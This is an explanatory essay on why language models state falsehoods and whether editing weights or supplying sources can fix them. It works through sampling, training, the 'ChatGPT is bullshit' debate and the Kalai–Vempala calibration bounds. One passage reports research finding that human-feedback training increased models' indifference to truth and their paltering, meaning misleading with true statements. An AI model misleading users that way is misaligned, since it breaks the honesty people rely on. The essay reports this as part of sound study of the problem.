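# Can a language model's factual errors be fixed by correcting its beliefs or its inputs?

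## How a language model comes to state something false

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, given the text so far, and writes by repeatedly choosing one using those probabilities. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. Some of their answers to factual questions are wrong, though they read as smoothly as the right ones. A false statement that a model presents as fact is a factual error, commonly called a hallucination.

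Developers have tried to fix factual errors by changing either what the model has stored or the text it works from. Some philosophers doubt that either approach suits a machine that merely continues text. How much each approach can help depends on how the false sentence arose.

We can follow the process through a single question, "To whom was Grete Stern married?" It is one of 19,249 questions that Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) assembled in *The Mirage of Model Editing* to test repairs to language models. Stern, born in 1904, was a German photographer who studied at the Bauhaus and spent most of her life in Argentina. Her husband was Horacio Coppola, an Argentine photographer. They married in 1935 and separated in 1941, according to the Jewish Women's Archive's *Grete Stern*, and later divorced, according to the New York Public Library's *Horacio Coppola*.

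### From the question to an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The context is all the tokens available to the model when it answers. It includes the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation and any attached documents. It also includes the system prompt, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes as standing instructions that the chatbot's operator silently puts before the user's text; the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ran to 1,700 words.

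The context goes into a network whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers, the weights. Out comes a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ / τ)

Here *u*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, and τ is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even as it rises. The table uses invented numbers to show what the formula might give for the next token after "Grete Stern was married to". The example assumes that only four tokens exist, each the whole first name of a man in Stern's life.

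| Next token | Where it leads | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horacio | Horacio Coppola, her husband | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Walter | Walter Peterhans, her photography teacher | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Ernst | Ernst Schneidler, her professor of graphic design | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Otto | Otto Umbehr, who sent her to Peterhans | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The program then samples a token, which means it draws one at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 1, if ten people asked the question, about five would get the true answer, "Horacio", and about three would get a false one, "Walter". The program adds the chosen token to the context and runs the network again. "Coppola" is close to certain to follow "Horacio", and "Peterhans" is close to certain to follow "Walter", because the model is then continuing a text in which Stern's husband is named Walter.

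Lowering the temperature helps only when the true answer is already the most probable one. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results, so the most probable answer gains at the expense of the rest. As the temperature approaches zero, the model produces "Horacio" every time. If the first two rows were swapped, halving the temperature would instead raise "Walter" from 0.50 to 0.68, and at zero the model would name Peterhans every time. A single false reply therefore doesn't show whether the model sampled a less probable answer or gave its most probable one.

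### Where the probabilities come from

The weights get their values in training. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and have it predict each token from the ones before. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the next token is "Horacio", the penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 3 if it gave it 0.05. An automatic procedure then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty.

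Training on a sentence like the Archive's "Grete Stern and Horacio Coppola were married in 1935" slightly raises the probability of "Horacio" in similar contexts. A sentence about Stern's lessons with Walter Peterhans raises the probability of "Walter" in contexts that are not very different from those. False sentences affect the probabilities in the same way as true ones, and Jurafsky and Martin note that this kind of training has no way to enforce truth.

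Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of texts or tasks. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into a chatbot. They first train the model on questions and instructions paired with suitable responses, then usually on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. A user's prompt changes only the context and the temporary activity inside the network.

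### Five sources of error

Suppose a chatbot replies that Grete Stern was married to Walter Peterhans. This error could have arisen in at least five ways, and the sentence would be the same in each case.

Training may have left no usable trace of the marriage in the model's weights. The model still has to produce a token, and the likely ones are names that fit the sentence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. We would expect such varied answers if the model were guessing.

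*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model lacks a fact entirely, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each model received the opening of the source article, cut off just before the answer, and either completed the sentence or answered a question about it. A fact counted as stored if more than half of the gradable replies to either task were right. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the smallest lacked 85% of the facts and the largest 23%. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models lacked only 2–5%. Developers are especially likely to train on Wikipedia, so models probably lack a larger share of the facts that appear only in an archive or local newspaper.

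A model can also learn an error from its training text. Bauhaus Kooperation's *Grete Stern* gives her married name as "Grete Copolla", but spells her husband's surname "Coppola" further down the same list. A slip like this hardly matters when a thousand other pages have the right spelling, but it might when only a handful of pages mention the person. The model is likely to repeat an error learned this way in the same form each time.

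Other facts were true when the model learned them but have since gone out of date. A model trained only on text from 1938, when Stern and Coppola ran a studio together in Buenos Aires, would learn that Coppola was Stern's husband. If someone asked it in 1950 for her husband's name, it would still name Coppola, though she had separated from him nine years earlier. The benchmark's question avoids this problem because it uses the past tense, but the answers to questions about who holds an office or what something costs can change.

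Surprisingly, a model can state something false even when its weights hold the correct fact, because it fails to recall it. The strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 26–34% when they had to answer directly. Letting the models think, by writing intermediate text before answering, cut the failures to 11–12%. A fact counted as recalled only if the model reliably answered four questions about it, including two that ran in reverse, from the answer back to the subject. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models trained to think had missed, but no more than 20% of the facts that had not passed the storage test. That difference is hard to explain if the missed facts were never in the weights.

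Two other experiments found similar evidence by looking inside the model. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) describes models that name Seattle as the capital of Washington state while also giving a high probability to Olympia, the correct answer. On questions from one database, the small model Llama 3 8B ranked the right answer first 17.2% of the time and among its top five 57.9% of the time. This is fairly weak evidence that the model had stored the answers, since a good guesser would also have the right name somewhere in its top five. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test, with about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three small models and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads from a model's internal activity whether an answer is correct.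 For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 tries. The researchers had to add the right answer to the list by hand, so the result concerns a model's ability to recognise an answer that it fails to produce.

Finally, the error may come from a document. Many chatbots now search for relevant pages and place them in the context before answering, a technique called retrieval. The model can misread these pages. The Archive's page on Stern has several details that could be misread, since it returns to Peterhans several times, mentions a brother named Walter, and introduces Coppola as a "fellow Peterhans student". Bauhaus Kooperation calls Coppola her "first husband", which could lead a model to invent a second. Kalai and colleagues distinguish errors that contradict the prompt from errors about the outside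 world, and their example of the first kind involves no retrieved document. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, even though the word was in the question.

### Two kinds of repair

Correcting a belief means changing a model's weights, or intervening directly in its internal activity, so that it treats a particular fact as true. "Belief" is a convenient term here, since researchers dispute whether models have beliefs. In the Stern example, someone would change the weights until the same bare question gave "Horacio" a probability of, say, 0.95.

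Fixing an input means changing the text in the model's context when it answers. One could reword the instructions, or put the Archive's sentence about the 1935 marriage before the question. The probability of "Horacio" might again rise to 0.95, but the weights would not change. If the sentence were then removed, the probabilities would return to those in the earlier table, with "Peterhans" at 0.30.

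Here "input" always means text that the model receives when it answers. Training text could also be called an input, but correcting "Copolla" in that text before pretraining affects the answer only through the weights.

### What it takes for a repair to be effective

People who report that a repair works may mean different things. The table lists five grades of effectiveness, from least to most demanding. Yang and colleagues list four properties that researchers usually test when they edit a model: reliability, generalization, portability and locality. These correspond to the first four rows. The first, second and fourth examples come from Yang and colleagues' test set.

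| Grade | What has to be true after the repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model answers the tested question correctly | "To whom was Grete Stern married?" Horacio Coppola |
| 2 | It also answers rewordings correctly | "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" Horacio Coppola |
| 3 | It answers questions that depend on the fact | "What was the home country of Grete Stern's husband?" Argentina |
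| 4 | Its unrelated answers are unharmed | "When was the clock tower built in London?" 1859 |
| 5 | Errors of the same kind become rarer | Fewer false spouses for other little-known photographers |

A repair can pass one test and fail the next because each question is a different context with its own table of probabilities. Raising the probability of "Horacio" after one wording does not by itself raise it after another. The tables mostly agree for facts learned in pretraining. Calderon and colleagues compared questions worded closely to the source with freer ones and found no significant difference in any of their 13 models. Facts inserted later seem to be more fragile. Yang and colleagues applied ROME, a method of knowledge editing (changing a small part of a model to alter one answer), to questions that a small Llama 2 model had got wrong. The edited model answered 58.5% of those questions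 correctly, and 41.1% of the rewordings.

A repair that only makes Coppola's name more likely as the next word may not help with questions that depend on the fact. To give the home country of Stern's husband, the model has to get from Stern to Coppola and then from Coppola to Argentina, and the repair may not help with the second step. Reversing the question also causes trouble, because "Who was Horacio Coppola's wife?" requires the token "Grete", which the repair did not promote. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question ran in the same direction as the source text, and 74% when it ran in reverse. When the questions were multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones.

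The risk of harming unrelated answers comes mainly from changing weights, because the same weights are used for many facts. A clumsy change that favours "Horacio" after questions about photographers' marriages could also make the model say that Coppola was married to Ellen Auerbach, Stern's studio partner. A sentence added to the context can't cause lasting harm of this kind, because it is gone when the next conversation starts.

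A repair that corrects only single facts cannot reach the fifth grade. Teaching a model whom Stern married doesn't help it name Auerbach's husband, so errors of this kind become rarer only if the model handles such questions differently in general, for instance by looking names up first or answering "I don't know" more often. A repair can also do well on the fifth grade while failing the first. A model that learned to answer "I don't know" about obscure marriages would state fewer falsehoods but still couldn't name Horacio Coppola.

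## The argument that correcting beliefs or inputs misreads the problem

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the University of Glasgow philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that both kinds of repair rest on a misunderstanding of the model. They object to calling a chatbot's false statements hallucinations. They write that the word leads people "to try to correct its beliefs, and fix its inputs", a strategy with "limited if any success".

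That remark is one sentence in a paper mostly about terminology, and its authors never set out the reasoning behind it as a list. Put together from the rest of the paper, it runs roughly like this:

1. Developers design language models to produce convincing, human-like text, not to represent the world.
2. A false statement is no "unusual or deviant form" of the model's normal process. The same process produces the true statements.
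3. To call a false statement a hallucination is to imply that the model misperceived something, or that it holds a false belief and is passing it on.
4. A model perceives nothing, and it probably has no beliefs that it means to share.
5. People who try to correct its beliefs or fix its inputs are therefore working on something that isn't there, and they should expect little success.

A model always has inputs, in the form of text in its context, but Hicks and colleagues deny that this text does for a model what eyesight does for a person. In *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* (Scientific American, 2024), they illustrated the difference with the dagger that Macbeth sees floating in front of him. Macbeth's eyesight normally keeps him in touch with the world, but in this case it fails. They argued that ChatGPT has no such normal state to fall away from, because it "never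 tries to represent the world". If a chatbot were misperceiving its sources, the obvious cure would be to give it access to real ones, so "fixing its inputs" mainly means connecting it to a database or a search engine.

### What bullshit adds to the argument

"Bullshit" is a technical term here, taken from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. A liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true so long as it has the right effect. One of the Glasgow philosophers' examples is a student who tries to sound knowledgeable without having done the reading. What the student says is bullshit even though some of it may well be right.

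Frankfurt also says, in places, that bullshitters deceive people about what they are up to. Hicks and colleagues call bullshit with that intention "hard" and bullshit without it "soft". They think ChatGPT may produce the hard kind, though they admit that this depends on contested views about whether a program can intend anything. The argument about repairs depends only on the soft kind, which they try to establish with a proof by cases. If ChatGPT has no intentions, then it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, its design is the best guide to them, and it is designed to produce convincing text. They conclude that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth in both cases.

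They point out that a rock is also indifferent to truth, but answer that it doesn't produce sentences that look like statements of fact.

This gives them an alternative to calling the errors hallucinations. A hallucination suggests faulty perception, so a doctor might examine the patient's eyes. A bluffing student has no comparable fault to find, because the student is also bluffing when the answers are right. They also reject "confabulation", a psychological term for filling a gap in memory with something made up, because it suggests that something special happens only when the answer is false.

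### The case about databases

The repair they discuss in most detail is connecting a model to a database. Their discussion has two parts because there are two ways to do this.

Developers can train the model on the database. This changes the probabilities of the words the model produces, so text resembling the database becomes more likely, but it does not guarantee that the model will reproduce what the database contains. A model trained on a register of marriages might learn to write fluent entries but get some of the couples wrong.

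Alternatively, the model can consult the database while it answers. It turns the user's question into a query, receives the reply as text in its context, and uses that to write an answer. Hicks and colleagues say the model may write the wrong query or misread the reply. Both steps use the same next-token prediction that produced the original error. A chatbot asked about Grete Stern's husband might search for "Grete Stern Walter Peterhans wedding", or find the right page and pick out the wrong man.

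They cite Chirag Shah and Emily Bender, who criticised plans to replace search engines with language models in a March 2022 paper, before ChatGPT existed. Shah and Bender argued that nothing in a language model's design handles arithmetic or reasoning about time, and that a model gets such questions right when it happens to put together the relevant strings from its training text. In their view, models make things up because nobody designed them to express an underlying body of information, and "they are only manipulating the form of language".

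Shah and Bender are right about the training task, but that task is a poor guide to the system's abilities. Suppose a model must complete "37 + 48 =" and thousands of similar sums, too many to memorise. The most reliable way to predict the next token is to add the numbers. Training that rewards only prediction can therefore favour a network that adds, even if no one designed it to.

The point about consulting a database is also correct, but how much it matters depends on how often each step fails. Suppose a chatbot words its query well 90% of the time, a good query finds a page with the answer 95% of the time, and the chatbot reads such a page correctly 95% of the time. If any failure leads to a wrong answer, the chatbot will name Stern's husband correctly about 81% of the time (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95). These figures are invented, like the 50% that the model managed unaided in the earlier example,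 but they show that consulting a database may be a large improvement even though every step can fail.

### Are the premises true?

The claim about design is weaker than it looks, partly because of Hicks and colleagues' own account of function. They say that ChatGPT has a function because something like artificial selection shaped it. Pretraining selects for good predictions, but developers then fine-tune the model with human feedback. In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) list factual accuracy among the aims of that stage, alongside fluent language and the avoidance of harmful output. If selection gives a thing its function, then accuracy is part of the function of a chatbot whose developers selected for it.

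In practice, fine-tuning may have the opposite effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduced a "Bullshit Index" to measure a model's indifference to truth, and reported that training on human feedback, a common method, was associated with more of it. Such training also made paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, more frequent and more harmful. These results raise a difficulty for the Glasgow argument. If one kind of training can increase a model's indifference to truth, another might reduce it, which would be unlikely if indifference were part of every language model's design.

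The premise that true and false answers share a process is correct at one level, since "Horacio" and "Walter" both come from the same random draw over the same table of probabilities. True and false answers can still differ inside the network. Gekhman and colleagues' probe used such a difference to recognise some right answers that the model never gave, and a repair could use one too.

Pantsar and Fabry usefully distinguish a chatbot's factual mistakes from bugs, where software doesn't run as its programmers intended. When ChatGPT gets a fact wrong, most likely the program ran as intended but training failed to pick up the pattern needed for the right answer, so a developer can't fix the mistake by finding and replacing a broken part.

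Pantsar and Fabry agree that the word "hallucination" fits badly. People hallucinate when they have a perceptual experience with nothing there to cause it, and there is no evidence that chatbots have perceptual experiences. Writing an answer is also closer to acting than to perceiving. But Pantsar and Fabry doubt that many people who use the word mean it literally. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 defined it as producing content that is "nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources", which doesn't mention perception. Hicks and colleagues offer no evidence that engineers chose their repairs because of the metaphor. An engineer could call every error a hallucination and still add a search engine only because it raised the score on a test.

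### Does the conclusion follow from them?

Suppose all four premises are true. We can write the probability that a model gives a certain answer as

*p*(answer | context, weights)

where the bar means "given". Correcting a belief changes the weights, and fixing an input changes the context. Either change can alter the probability of the answer, and the process of drawing tokens stays exactly the same. When a repair raises "Horacio" from 50% to 95%, as in the earlier example, false answers fall from one in two to one in twenty, and the model is no more concerned with the truth than before.

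So the argument is not valid without a further premise, something like "only working on the beliefs or perceptions behind a model's false statements can make them rarer." Hicks and colleagues describe a counterexample themselves when they say that raising a model's temperature setting makes it more likely to produce falsehoods. Lowering the temperature again must then make falsehoods less likely, and temperature is neither a belief nor a perception.

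A better version of the argument accepts that repairs can reduce errors, but denies that they make the system track the truth. A system tracks the truth if its answer would have been different had the facts been different. An editor might change a model's weights so that it names Horacio Coppola as Stern's husband. If the editor had misread the biography and entered Walter Peterhans, the same procedure would have installed the wrong name just as easily, and nothing in the model would necessarily have prevented it. Adding a page to the context raises the same worry, since a model that relies on the page may repeat its mistakes. In both cases the truth comes from a person or document outside the model, and the repair only shifts the model's probabilities towards it.

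This version of the argument is much harder to dismiss. It explains why correcting one fact doesn't make the model's answer about another photographer's marriage any more reliable, and why someone has to keep supplying corrections as the world changes. It also gives users a reason for caution, because they can't tell from an answer's wording whether a correction covers it.

But many useful things fail the standard it sets. A printed encyclopedia depends on its editors to track the truth, and readers rely on the whole arrangement. A chatbot that reads a well-kept archive before answering is part of a similar arrangement. If Stern had married someone else, the archive would probably have a different name in it, and so would the answer. That is most of what matters to a person who wants to know whom Stern married. The stronger argument therefore counts against repairing a model once and leaving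 it alone, but much less against repairs that keep it connected to a good source.

### Replies from other philosophers

Several philosophers have responded to the Glasgow paper, and most of them argue about whether "bullshit" is the right word. Their reasons have different implications for fixing a model's factual errors.

Fisher (2024) accepts the comparison with bullshitting but thinks Frankfurt's definition can't apply directly to something without a mind. Someone can only be indifferent to the truth of what they say if they are saying something, which normally takes an intention. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. Fisher therefore proposes a definition of "mindless bullshitting" that leaves out mental states. A system does it when it answers a factual question without having assessed whether its answer is true or false.

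On this definition a chatbot can stop. It could check a draft against online sources before the user sees it, or recognise a factual question early and pass it to a search tool or to a program such as Wolfram Alpha, which computes answers from stored data. Fisher's example is a question about the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond. In October 2023 ChatGPT told a detailed story about a garden party in 1992. In November it replied that there was no record of such an event. Fisher took this as a sign that ChatGPT might have begun to check its answers, but admitted that the cause was unknown. Two replies are weak evidence, because a model that samples its words can answer the same question differently on the same day.

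The definition is more valuable than the example because it distinguishes checking an answer from getting it right, which the Glasgow argument conflates. Fisher says that the checked answer need not be true and that the source need not be good. A chatbot that faithfully consults a bad website is therefore no longer bullshitting, even though its answer is still wrong. A chatbot whose weights have been edited to favour "Horacio" gives the right answer without checking anything, so by Fisher's test it is still bullshitting. Hicks and colleagues would presumably reply that a check carried out by next-token prediction is no real check. Fisher would answer that a poor attempt at verification is still an attempt, much as a person who relies on weak evidence isn't thereby a bullshitter.

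According to the talk *Output first* (2026), Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) argue that an account of bullshit in language models should focus on what a model produces rather than how it produces it. The talk finds their case compelling but notes that they don't work out such an account in detail. Their proposal matters here because the Glasgow argument depends heavily on process. If true and false answers both count as bullshit only because the same mechanism produced them, judging the outputs instead removes the reason for grouping them together. A repair that improved the answers could then reduce the bullshit, regardless of how the model produced them. In *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, Tigard (2025) argues that anyone making the accusation should first understand how these systems function, what they produce and what bullshit is.

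In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) complains that Fisher, Tigard, and Gunkel and Coghlan failed to meet the Glasgow argument fully on its own terms. Routledge's shorter article for university staff, *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), gives the main objections. Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive that threatens respect for truth, and a chatbot has none. Without the motive, indifference to truth is harmless. An actor rehearsing a script is also indifferent to whether the lines are true, and nobody would call that bullshitting. Hicks and colleagues can answer that soft bullshit, as they define it, never required a motive, but then they need to explain why the actor isn't bullshitting. They could say that a chatbot's answer, unlike a script, is usually offered as fact.

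Routledge's other objection, which bears more directly on repairs, is that a model that responds only to patterns in text can still track truth indirectly. People use a compass to find geographic north, even though it responds only to the Earth's magnetic field. Similarly, the most likely next word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true. How well a model tracks truth this way depends on its training data and fine-tuning.

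The Glasgow philosophers grant that true sentences may be likelier continuations than false ones if people are right more often than chance, and that ChatGPT sometimes tracks truth "indirectly, and incidentally". The dispute is over whether this tracking is incidental. A compass needle's alignment with magnetic north isn't incidental, since that is why people make compasses. Navigators also correct for the gap between magnetic and geographic north by looking up the local difference and adding or subtracting it, which works even though the needle doesn't care where north is. But a compass becomes unreliable near the magnetic poles, where the horizontal pull on the needle is weak, and a model is similarly unreliable about a person whom only a handful of pages mention.

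Pantsar and Fabry would drop the psychological vocabulary. They object that even soft bullshit, as Hicks and colleagues define it, involves a speaker with an "agenda", which ChatGPT doesn't have. They find the case for hard bullshit weaker still, because describing a program *as if* it intended to deceive doesn't show that it does, and its developers' intentions are a separate matter. Hicks and colleagues had warned that the word "hallucination" encourages people to treat chatbots as human, and Pantsar and Fabry think "bullshitting" does too. They prefer "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong".

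They accept nearly everything in the original argument that concerns perception, and they deny that chatbots hallucinate. They think some mistakes are inevitable given how the models work, but still find it reasonable to try to reduce their number. Their position shows that someone can reject the hallucination metaphor and still support efforts to fix the errors.

### The evidence for "limited if any success"

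The conceptual claim that language models are indifferent to truth could still hold however many repairs succeeded. If a chatbot answered every question about photographers' marriages correctly, Hicks and colleagues could still call it a bullshitter that happened to be right. But the claim that repairs have had little success is based on experiments, so it can go out of date.

Hicks and colleagues published their paper in June 2024 and drew mostly on work from 2023. One of their main examples is a test in which Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson connected GPT-4 to Wolfram Alpha. Hicks and colleagues say the connection moderately improved results on simple mathematical questions, but GPT-4 still made regular mistakes, especially on problems that took several steps. They add that chatbots with access to search engines or other databases were still fairly likely to provide fake information without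 very specific instructions. They later write that attempts to put chatbots in touch with real sources "have failed". Since the Wolfram Alpha connection did improve results, "failed" is accurate only if the aim was to remove the errors completely.

All of this evidence concerns inputs. The other half of their claim is about correcting beliefs, but they cite no experiment in which anyone edited a fact in a model's weights. When they discuss training on a database, they explain why correcting beliefs might not work but don't measure whether it does.

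They also considered OpenAI's plan to train models to reason step by step, which they thought costly and unlikely to solve the problem completely. They wondered whether the result would still be a large language model "rather than some broader form of AI". That doubt could make the claim almost impossible to refute, since a system that became accurate enough might no longer count as a language model. Models that write out intermediate steps have since become common, and they still produce those steps one token at a time. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, this kind of reasoning more than halved the strongest models' failures to recall stored facts.

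## Why training produces errors even from accurate text

The Glasgow philosophers pointed out that the same process produces true and false answers, but that doesn't tell us how often the answers will be false. Kalai and colleagues found a way to calculate a minimum rate. They proved that a base model, which has been pretrained but not yet fine-tuned, will state falsehoods if it learns to predict its training text well, even if that text contains no false sentences. For some kinds of fact, they could also estimate how many.

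### From writing to judging

The proof compares writing true statements with judging whether a given statement is true. Any language model can be used as a judge by accepting the statements to which it gives a probability above some cutoff. So if the training text leaves no way to judge statements reliably, the model can't reliably write true ones either.

To make this exact, take all the plausible statements of one kind, such as every sentence of the form "Person X was born on date Y". Call the set of true ones *V* and the set of false ones *E*, and write |*V*| and |*E*| for the number of statements in each. The judge takes a test in which half the statements come from the training text, so they are true, and half are random picks from *E*. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Then:

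error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |*V*| / |*E*| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a statement the model writes is false, and the misjudgement rate is the share of the test that the judge gets wrong. The ratio |*V*| / |*E*| is small for birthdays, because each person has one true date and 364 false ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model writes statements above the cutoff and how often such statements occur in the training text.

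To see why, suppose the judge accepts a false statement. That statement makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice its share of the test. Now suppose the judge rejects some true statements that make up 20% of the training text, and so 10% of the test. If the model is calibrated, about 20% of what it writes must fall below the cutoff. There are only |*V*| true statements, and each one below the cutoff has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so they can make up very little of that 20%, and nearly all the rest must be false.

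This argument would also apply to a model that composed whole documents at once instead of one token at a time, as long as it matched the probabilities of its training text. Errors of this kind are therefore poor evidence of a flaw specific to next-token prediction.

### Facts that follow no pattern

The bound is most useful for facts that nobody could infer from other facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which introduced this theory, calls such facts arbitrary and contrasts them with systematic ones, such as 572 being less than 120,523. A model can learn the rule for comparing numbers and apply it to new numbers, but no rule gives the year a novel was published. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) illustrates this with *The Shining*, published in 1977.

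For arbitrary facts, the error rate depends on how much the training text leaves out. We can't count the missing facts directly, but we can estimate their total probability from the facts that appear exactly once, using a method of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953. If a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Kalai and Vempala applied the same reasoning to facts and concluded that a calibrated model's error rate should be at least about the share of training statements whose fact appears only once.

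Here is an invented example with 10,000 people, whose birthdays appear in 10,000 training statements altogether.

| How often the birthday appears | People | Training statements | What the base model does when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than once | 1,000 | 8,000 | Gives the right date |
| Exactly once | 2,000 | 2,000 | Gives the right date, if its memory is good |
| Never | 7,000 | 0 | Guesses |

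Birthdays that appear once account for 2,000 of the 10,000 statements, or 20%. By Turing's method, about 20% of new questions will concern someone in the bottom row, if the questions mention people about as often as the training text does. The model can only guess these people's birthdays, and it is right once in 365 tries, so about 19.9% of all its answers are false.

Kalai and colleagues say, more loosely, that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, we should expect base models to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. In the theory, the errors fall on the 7,000 people who never appear, not on the 2,000 who appear once. We use the 2,000 only to estimate how often the people who never appear will come up. The 20% is a share of statements, and it equals a share of people here only because I chose 10,000 of each. If users asked about all 10,000 people equally often, the model would be wrong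 about 70% of the time.

The full theorem has correction terms. With probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2 / |*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − δ

where *s* is the share of training statements whose fact appears once, *N* is the number of training statements, and |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question, which is 364 for birthdays. With *N* = 10,000 the third term is about 0.90, so the formal guarantee is empty in the example above. With a billion statements and the same 20%, that term shrinks to 0.005 and a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18.9% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate would be at most 20.0% in that case, so the minimum is close to what a model could achieve.

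The main step in the proof is that training can't depend on the birthday of someone the text never mentions. We can therefore treat that birthday as if it were drawn at random after training ended, so no training method could help the model predict it.

### What happens without the assumptions

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. If a model wrote statements above the cutoff less often than they appear in the training text, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the training penalty, and training adjusts the model to reduce that penalty. Fine-tuning can undo this calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterward.

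The minimum error rate applies only to calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that has a calculator and a stored list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never makes an error, but it predicts text very badly. Kalai and Vempala had already warned that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable.

But giving up calibration is not enough to prevent errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied any model that sometimes produces statements absent from its training text. Suppose one in a thousand such statements is true, and nothing in the text helps to identify the true ones. On average, 99.9% of the new statements the model produces will then be false, whether or not it is calibrated. Adding more text doesn't help as long as the model keeps producing new statements it can't check.

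Das and Srivastava's strong conclusion rests on a strong assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This fits strangers' birthdays but not arithmetic, or a question that the model could answer by combining two facts it knows. They tested the idea on simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews and found that errors rose closely in step with novelty. But they counted a text as an error if it couldn't pass as a review, so the experiment has little bearing on factual errors. They also suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce errors without stopping it from saying new things.

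The theorem allows the model to abstain, but a calibrated base model abstains only as often as people do in its training text, and people seldom write that they don't know a stranger's birthday. If developers later trained the model in the example to abstain about the 7,000 missing people, it would make no errors but would still answer only 80% of the questions. In OpenAI's summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues write that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. They say models keep guessing because tests give no credit for "I don't know".

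### What cleaner text can remove

The theorem assumes that the training text has no errors, so cleaning the text can't bring a calibrated model below the minimum error rate. Correcting mistakes doesn't add facts that the text leaves out, such as a person's birthday.

Cleaning the training text removes errors that a model would otherwise copy. Correcting "Copolla" on the Bauhaus page would help a model that had learned the misspelling there, and removing conspiracy theories should make a model less likely to repeat them. Kalai and colleagues call this copying "garbage in, garbage out" and expect it to add errors beyond the minimum they derive for error-free text.

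Adding text can help, because a new archive may contain the missing facts, but it will usually also bring in new people who appear only once. Kalai and Vempala note that in many large collections, the share of items that occur once stays about constant as the collection grows. They also mention that developers remove duplicates from training text. This is normally good practice, but it can reduce the number of times a fact is mentioned from five to one.

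This explanation does not cover some well-known errors. Chatbots became notorious for inventing the titles of academic articles, yet most real articles appear many times in reference lists, indexes and CVs. Kalai and Vempala therefore find no statistical reason for a model to invent titles, and suggest limited memory as one possible cause. Miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK has a different cause. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so most of the letters are not separate in its input. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier model was a poor fit for the task, since the two models probably had similar training text.

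### Errors about facts that the text does contain

Several papers from 2026 argue that missing facts are only part of the reason models make factual errors. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a setting where the training text contains every fact and no mistakes, and the model may reject any claim it doesn't recognise. The model's only limitation is its memory. They prove that the most efficient use of that memory makes the model confident about all the true facts and equally confident about some false claims.

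Their formula shows that a model that accepts every true fact and a fraction ε of false claims needs log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. Accepting 1% of false claims takes about 6.6 bits per fact, but because there are 365 possible birthdays, this model would accept three or four of them for each person missing from its training data. To bring the chance of accepting any date for such a person below 1%, it would need about 15 bits per fact, nearly twice what it takes to specify a date. A stricter cutoff doesn't remove the need for more memory, because the model would reject true facts along with the false ones.

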